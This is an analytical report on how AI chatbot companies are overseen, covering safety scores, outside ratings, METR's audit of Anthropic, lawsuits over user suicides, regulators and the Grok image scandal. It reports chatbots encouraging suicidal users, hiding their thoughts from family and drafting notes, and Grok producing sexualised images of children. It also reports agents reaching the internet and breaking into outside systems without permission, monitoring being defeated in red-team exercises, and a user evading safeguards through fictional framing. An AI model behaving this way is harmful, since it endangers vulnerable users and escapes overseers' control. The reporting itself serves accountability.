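The scores in the table measure how often GPT-5's answers met OpenAI's own guidelines in difficult conversations, with more than 1,000 conversations for each type of problem. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so a score of 91% does not mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad answer. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, the hardest setting.

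Clinicians also found that the October model gave fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o: 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer on psychosis and other serious mental illness, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These improvements appear smaller than those measured by automated scoring, though the baseline model was different. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a competent psychiatrist would probably have considered some answers wrong even though they met OpenAI's guidelines.

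The GPT-5 model that OpenAI released to the public in August met the guidelines in only 27% of the hard conversations about psychosis and mania. OpenAI didn't add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests until the October announcement, months after the flattery incident. The main failure here seems to have been that no rule required a new model to reach a set score on those subjects before release.

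All these scores are for versions of one product, and OpenAI both wrote the guidelines and ran the tests. They can't be used to judge whether a person in crisis would be safer with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. To compare them, someone would have to test each product on the same conversations, including long ones, and have clinicians grade the answers without knowing which product produced them.

OpenAI also estimated that bad answers in real conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after, so the estimate doesn't show how many bad answers remain. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people got one important answer a week. After a 65% cut, there would still be 42,000 bad answers a week if the old rate was 10%, or 4,200 if it was 1%.

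### What only the company can measure

OpenAI could learn much more from a staged release. Suppose an update raises the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%. In a test on 10,000 people, the expected weekly number would rise from 15 to 16.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a trial on 1% of ChatGPT's users, or nine million people, it would rise from 13,500 to 14,850. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 250, so the company could detect the increase within a week. If it released the update to everyone without checking for this effect, about 135,000 more people would show these signs every week.

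Staff would still have to interpret the difference, because a warmer chatbot might lead more people to confide suicidal thoughts they already had. That would raise the count without doing harm, and might help some of them. To distinguish harm from increased disclosure, the company would need to read a sample of the conversations and follow up with users who agreed to it, or work with health services that know what happened to them. In its October post, OpenAI compared how different versions answered people in distress, but it did not publish a comparison of how many people showed distress with each version.

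Outsiders can only partly get around this. They can send a chatbot scripted messages and grade the answers, but this doesn't measure how often real users write such messages. They can also ask users to share their records. Zhao and colleagues asked two weeks after their experiment ended, and 326 of the 625 participants agreed, far too few to study something that affects one or two people in a thousand. The company has the full conversations, the date of every change and the error rates of its own detectors, and it can give different versions to randomly chosen users. It can let academics take part in this kind of work, as in Fang and colleagues' study, which OpenAI staff helped write, but the company decides which questions they can ask.

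## What outside ratings and audits find

Outsiders can try to judge how well an AI company oversees its products by grading what it publishes or by asking for internal access. Grading published material is much easier, and researchers can do it for many companies at once. But a company's documents may make its oversight look better than it is.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and press reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five returned.

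Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew well, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, using the American scale from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and then averaged the six domain scores. One domain, "existential safety", covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

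| Company | Overall (winter 2025 grade) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C, 2.28 (C+) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C, 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+, 1.32 (D) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
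| Z.ai | D-, 0.88 (D) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D-, 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F, 0.65 (D) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F, 0.47 (D) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F, 0.33 (not graded) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's score of 2.28 shows how the grading works. On risk assessment, two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, but it had finished some outside testing only after a period of broad internal use. On safety frameworks, reviewers objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Its benchmark results were strong, but reviewers also considered a lawsuit over a user's suicide. OpenAI is one of only two companies with a published whistleblowing policy, though reviewers thought its record fell short of that policy.

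OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is weak evidence that its oversight got worse. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI scored 2.28. If five experts graded each domain, two of them raising one grade by a single step would have been about enough to make up the difference. One passage in the institute's own text still lists OpenAI at C+. The published score is higher than 2.10, the average of the lowest scores that would earn OpenAI's six letter grades, apparently because the institute rounds each domain down to a letter but averages the unrounded scores. The two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is much harder to attribute to small differences in grading.

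The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children and altered photographs to undress people. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if risks became too high. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

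None of the 37 indicators directly measures change control, although a failure of change control caused one of the best-known chatbot incidents. The closest indicator is probably whether a company publishes its system prompts and their history. xAI could have earned credit for this in July 2025, even though its published history was incomplete.

### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only how much companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on a 100-point scale, with indicators in 15 areas, from training data to monitoring after release. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own transparency reports. Stanford researchers wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

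The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 41, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14, according to a copy of a Stanford article posted on Writing Partners. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

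The drop in the average score somewhat exaggerates the decline in transparency, because Stanford also made several indicators harder and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. Without xAI and Midjourney, the average would have been about 46, still a drop of 12 points. The scores of individual companies are clearer evidence. Of the six companies that Stanford has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report.

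The index measures transparency, so a company could score well by accurately describing poor oversight. A customer would be wrong to read IBM's score of 95 as a safety rating.

### What the documents leave out

Reliance on public documents is a bigger problem for the AI Safety Index because it tries to judge safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling whether a company is doing little about safety or just not disclosing much of its work.

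The incidents of summer 2026 show how much such a rating can miss. By 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI staff had known for about a week that some agents were reaching the internet without permission. Anthropic's models had already broken into outside organisations' systems, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and Anthropic first overall. Those rankings could be right, since the other companies may have been worse. The reviewers also complained that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, which is a relevant weakness.

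Reviewers also disagreed about how to grade companies when there was little evidence either way. Z.ai got an F for governance with no reported case of retaliation against a whistleblower, while Alibaba Cloud got a D- despite a documented case.

A company with a poor grade can fairly object that it does more than it publishes. The institute's survey lets companies fill the gaps, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return it. Chinese companies could add that they follow national law instead of publishing voluntary policies, so the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese rules in each domain. Among current harms, the index also mentions American allegations that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have military ties, which both companies deny.

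Other objections are harder to answer. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so a company can't tell whether one unusually harsh reviewer pulled its score down. The panel includes the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator under "information sharing" measures agreement with a policy more than openness, because it is based on whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

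### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has had much better access. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews. Anthropic also gave it data on training, computing power, unreleased models' benchmark scores and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

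METR was investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which has little to do with Claude's behavior toward users. But METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing, a comparison that neither index can include.

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it if capabilities are improving (or it expects them to improve) at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

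According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a confidential version of the report was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but it made the threshold seem further away than Anthropic's staff thought it might be.

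METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The week the review was published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

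The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

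Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a document that taught rivals to speed up could make a race more dangerous. But the same explanation would also justify hiding ordinary commercial secrets, and readers can't tell which kind of information was withheld. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone Anthropic had not chosen see the evidence.

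Anthropic also controlled part of the agenda. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

Anthropic's control over publication has not stopped METR from criticising it. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed a lighter review in October by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but removed nothing. METR (2025) judged the company's redactions to an earlier report justified on balance. Still, when companies can veto reviews, the published ones may not be representative, because the public might never hear of one that was blocked.

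METR has also tested whether companies' monitoring works. In an exercise published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did much the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reported that it had fixed the flaws affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this. An auditor could run an equivalent test on a chatbot by trying to put an unapproved line into the system prompt and recording who stops it, which would reveal more about change control than a published policy does.

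### Illinois's audit duty

All of these reviews needed the company's permission. Illinois plans to require large frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit from 2028 under a state law, SB 315, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California and New York have similar safety laws, but advocates failed to get an audit requirement into either. All three states use nearly identical definitions, and California counts a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

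Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so a user could not sue under it. The law focuses on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The audits are therefore unlikely to examine flattery or how a chatbot answers a suicidal user. The EU's Digital Services Act and California's chatbot law are more relevant to those issues.

The value of the audits will depend heavily on the standard auditors apply. If they check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework can pass easily, as Meta could have under its old chatbot rules. Companies also now release models every few weeks, so an annual audit would cover few of them before launch. And if only the attorney general reads the results, customers still can't compare companies.

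The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to build up expertise. They will need many people. METR spent roughly half a person-year on what was mainly one question at one company.

### What an auditor stands to lose

Financial auditing shows how other business with a client can threaten an auditor's independence. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there, so it risked losing more than its audit fee if it upset Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit and makes independent directors responsible for hiring them. An AI auditor's independence likewise depends partly on what else the company could take away if it disliked the result.

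METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it doesn't need Anthropic's money because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. But it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether they let it in again. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry after their investigation at OpenAI. A law requiring companies to admit auditors would reduce this pressure, but a company that could choose its auditor might still pick a lenient one.

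Jobs can also create conflicts of interest. Anthropic offered a position to one member of the METR team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Kevin Klyman, who worked on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Rishi Bommasani reviewed his contributions. Such conflicts will probably be common, because few people have the skills for this work and AI companies want to hire many of them.

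Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic uses the consulting firm Accenture. Enron's auditor also earned consulting fees from Enron, and a similar question for Accenture is whether it also earns money from business connected to Anthropic's models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had a related complaint about Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which offer to pay outside testers.

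Unpaid auditors probably cannot examine every large developer, so someone will have to pay for audits. If developers paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned the auditors, an auditor would not lose its next job for writing a critical report.

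## What lawsuits and consumer-protection cases have achieved

If a lawsuit against an AI company survives the company's early attempts to end it, the people suing can usually compel the company to hand over internal documents and question its staff under oath, a stage called discovery. They can then ask a jury for money or a judge for an order. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can demand documents even before they sue.

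By December 2026, these powers had led to some settlements, a few court orders and several early rulings on which claims could proceed. No court in the cases below had yet decided whether a chatbot caused someone's death.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused actual harm. If OpenAI cut a test short, for example, the claimant needs to know what the company skipped and what a careful company would have done.

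In a product liability case, the claimant must prove that the chatbot is a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused harm. Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages even if it was careful. The defect can be a flawed design or a missing warning. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit that alleges both, brought over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user.

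Under a California rule, once claimants prove that a product's design caused an injury, the company may have to show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This could help claimants a good deal.

Strict liability covers products, not services such as a lawyer's advice. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families suing it reply that OpenAI made defective design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

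Causation is likely to be difficult to prove, because a chat log can't show what someone who died would have done without the chatbot. But it can show what the chatbot told them an hour before their death, which is better evidence than most victims of pollution have.

### The companies' defences

AI companies argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what a chatbot writes. Courts have long rejected most attempts to hold publishers and filmmakers liable for what their audiences did, and the companies want the same treatment.

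Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms immunity by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material provided by others. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the answers. Even social media companies, which host other people's posts, have had trouble using it against claims about design. In November 2025 a California judge rejected the defence in cases over harm to young users' mental health and sent three of the cases to trial, as Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*.

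Companies also blame the user. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's answer that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Misuse is generally a better defence when the company could not have foreseen it. That is harder to argue about suicidal users, because OpenAI counts them every week.

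### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that makes the app, its founders and Google. She alleged that he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, that it had presented itself as a real person, and that he had taken its last messages as encouragement to die.

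On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of age checks, for instance. Conway also found that the company had a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

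The judge was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to an Associated Press report republished by MTSU. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also kept Google in the case, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and that its staff had raised concerns about the technology in 2021.

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss and, as The Dispatch explained, had to take Garcia's allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that the app killed anyone. Google had not yet had a chance to show what it had done about its employees' concerns.

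Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called the ruling "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry. He argued that words strung together are speech by definition and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing its output. He also cited an Illinois case in which a court rejected similar claims about the game platform Roblox on free-speech grounds. FIRE, a free-speech group, complained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave the First Amendment only a "cursory analysis".

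Goldman's point about design and content is strong for some defects and weak for others. A company can add an age check without changing what its chatbot tells adults, but the alleged defect of flattery consists entirely of what the chatbot writes.

The case reportedly settled in January 2026, before these arguments could be tested further. Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk* describes the settlement as part of a package that included similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. The companies did not publish the terms. Other judges can consider Conway's opinion but don't have to follow it, and there was no public trial at which staff would have had to explain their decisions.

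### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. It also alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

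One of the family's two main allegations about OpenAI's oversight is that the company squeezed months of safety tests for GPT-4o into a week in May 2024 to compete with Google's Gemini, and that Altman personally overruled staff who objected. OpenAI did not directly address this allegation when the family first sued, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*.

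A related complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." The *Washington Post* had published that quote in July 2024, so it did not come from discovery. It supports the claim that the launch was rushed, but the family must also connect the rush to the death. OpenAI still had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, so another two months of the same tests might well have missed the problem. A jury could find the lack of such a test careless in itself, which might be an easier case to make.

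The family's other allegation is that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm twice. ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss the subject. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly dropped that rule and told the model to give users a space to feel heard, and not to change the subject or quit the conversation. On 12 February 2025 it allegedly took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". The family says Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

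OpenAI published versions of its Model Spec on both dates, so outsiders can compare the wording. The dispute is about motive and effect. The family believes OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged. But a flat refusal isn't obviously safer, since a person in crisis who gets one may stop asking for help. The rise in Adam's use after February is also weak evidence about the rule change, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have used ChatGPT more anyway. If the allegation is true, the people in charge of the rules changed them, as at Meta, and nobody bypassed a safeguard.

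OpenAI denies responsibility. It said that Adam had been having suicidal thoughts for years, had sought advice elsewhere, including on a suicide forum, and had got around safeguards by pretending that his questions were about a fictional character. It also said ChatGPT had advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. Even if all of that is true, OpenAI could still be partly liable, because a California jury can divide the fault and reduce the damages accordingly.

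### The related cases

In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the claimants (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, and the two sides still disagreed over whether ChatGPT is a product.

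Other courts have made mostly procedural rulings. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the state cases would not resolve all of the suit's claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In September another federal judge declined to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes made with Grok (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

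A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying that ChatGPT had deepened her former boyfriend's fixation on her and that he was stalking her. In the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account. A human reviewer allegedly decided the next day that the closure was a mistake and restored the account, even though the chats named people he was targeting. If this is accurate, the failure occurred in human review, after the automated system had correctly flagged him.

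OpenAI suspended the account the day before she sued and said it had only just learned of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. Within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order came quickly because her request was narrow and urgent, and the judge could grant it without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective.

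### What consumer-protection agencies can do

The FTC can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the FTC could use this power against a company that hides known dangers in its AI or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

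The FTC has used its general consumer-protection power on a small scale. It alleged that DoNotPay advertised a chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this power. Instead, it gets an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

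In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor these products for harm to children. The companies must answer, but the orders don't accuse them of anything or require them to change a product. The FTC's comparable study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024. At that pace, its report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

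States have been more aggressive. Kentucky has sued Character.AI, and Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text, but they filed separately, so nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

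The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also object to its collection of children's data, and Iowa also makes a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix see the states' action against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, which led to a settlement in August, as a model for these cases. The cases have not yet shown whether that approach works against a chatbot company.

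A state that sues for deception avoids several of the problems the families face. It generally doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product or caused a particular death. Free speech is also a weaker defence, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. But a company can comply by promising less. OpenAI could answer much of the complaint by no longer describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, without making any teenager safer.

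### What changed in the products

On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, such as how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). It introduced parental controls about five weeks later. In October it announced better scores on suicidal conversations and new standard tests for emotional reliance. California has since named a chatbot law after Adam Raine.

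Character.AI made a bigger change. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, it announced that it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. The FTC's inquiry was six weeks old by then, and Garcia's case had generated much of the news coverage, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuit achieved by itself. But the company gave up many of its keenest users, which is good evidence that the combined pressure was serious.

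OpenAI's changes may not have been enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. According to his family's lawsuit, he told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it helped him. His father said the family had never worried about the technology, and parental controls do little when parents see no reason to turn them on.

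Lawsuits have revealed less about internal oversight than one would expect from the number filed. The most useful evidence has come from depositions in cases about other matters, such as Ilya Sutskever's in Elon Musk's suit, or from chats that judges released, as in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The chats show how the product behaved but not who approved it. State investigators may learn more, and Kentucky's complaint already cites Character.AI's own records.

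| Case | Filed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Most claims survived after 7 months; reported settlement after about 15 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Coordinated with 32 other cases; liability undecided after 15 months |
| Stalking case against OpenAI | April 2026 | Account kept blocked and chat logs ordered within days |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Less than two months old |

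OpenAI will have replaced GPT-4o many times by the time a jury considers it. The threat of damages can still affect the next release, but only if enough victims sue. As an illustration, if ChatGPT made things seriously worse for one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, that would be 1,200 people. Even if all 33 coordinated cases came from that week, fewer than 3% of those people would have sued.

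### When the defendant cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, though the lawsuits probably added to its financial problems. Disney's $20 million offer for some of its assets set the minimum for an auction. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). The sale still needed the court's approval.

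A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits for money against the company. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, and injured people usually share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Suppose a hypothetical company owes $50 million, including $20 million to such lenders, and families win another $30 million in damages. A $32 million sale would leave $12 million to cover $60 million of ordinary claims, or 20 cents on the dollar. Legal fees for the bankruptcy would reduce that amount, and insurance might add to it.

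The buyer in a sale like this can usually take the assets free of most old claims. The chatbots then keep running under a new owner, while people they have already harmed have to claim against what is left of the old company. Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case mattered because, if a court accepts that a model's supplier can share the blame for an app built on it, victims may have a solvent company to sue.

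Attorneys general had some influence over the sale. Two days after the filing, a coalition of them filed a notice reserving their right to object and told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company now says that the buyer will receive user data, except for under-18s' accounts and data. The states may have won some protection for children's privacy, but it does not compensate anyone for an injury.

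### Proposals in Congress

In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bipartisan AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. That would settle the argument now holding up the San Francisco cases, at least for claims under the new law. Merken and Scarcella also describe a Senate proposal for a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI companies for evidence that they are taking precautions.

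Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would limit lawsuits against AI developers when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client, provided that the developer publishes certain information about the model. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. The bill would not block a case like the Raines', because no professional is involved when a teenager talks to ChatGPT alone.

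Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could limit these suits far more, because the families' claims and the attorneys general's cases both rest mainly on state law. Most of the suits could continue if Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI. But overriding any state rule as applied to an AI model could end many of them, and the families would then need a federal right to sue. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

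## What regulators can demand of chatbots with large audiences

Online-safety laws in Britain and the European Union let regulators require companies to look for risks in their products, and fine them for doing this badly, before anyone has been hurt. Legislators wrote these laws mainly with social media in mind. The laws' first hard test involving a chatbot came at the end of 2025, when Grok began altering images of people to undress them at users' request.

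### The Grok images

Users of X can ask Grok's account to alter someone's photograph, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began flooding it with requests to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

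The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexual comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The centre took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, and used AI to help classify them. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The sample contained 12,995 such images, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The centre identified 101 sexualised images of children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

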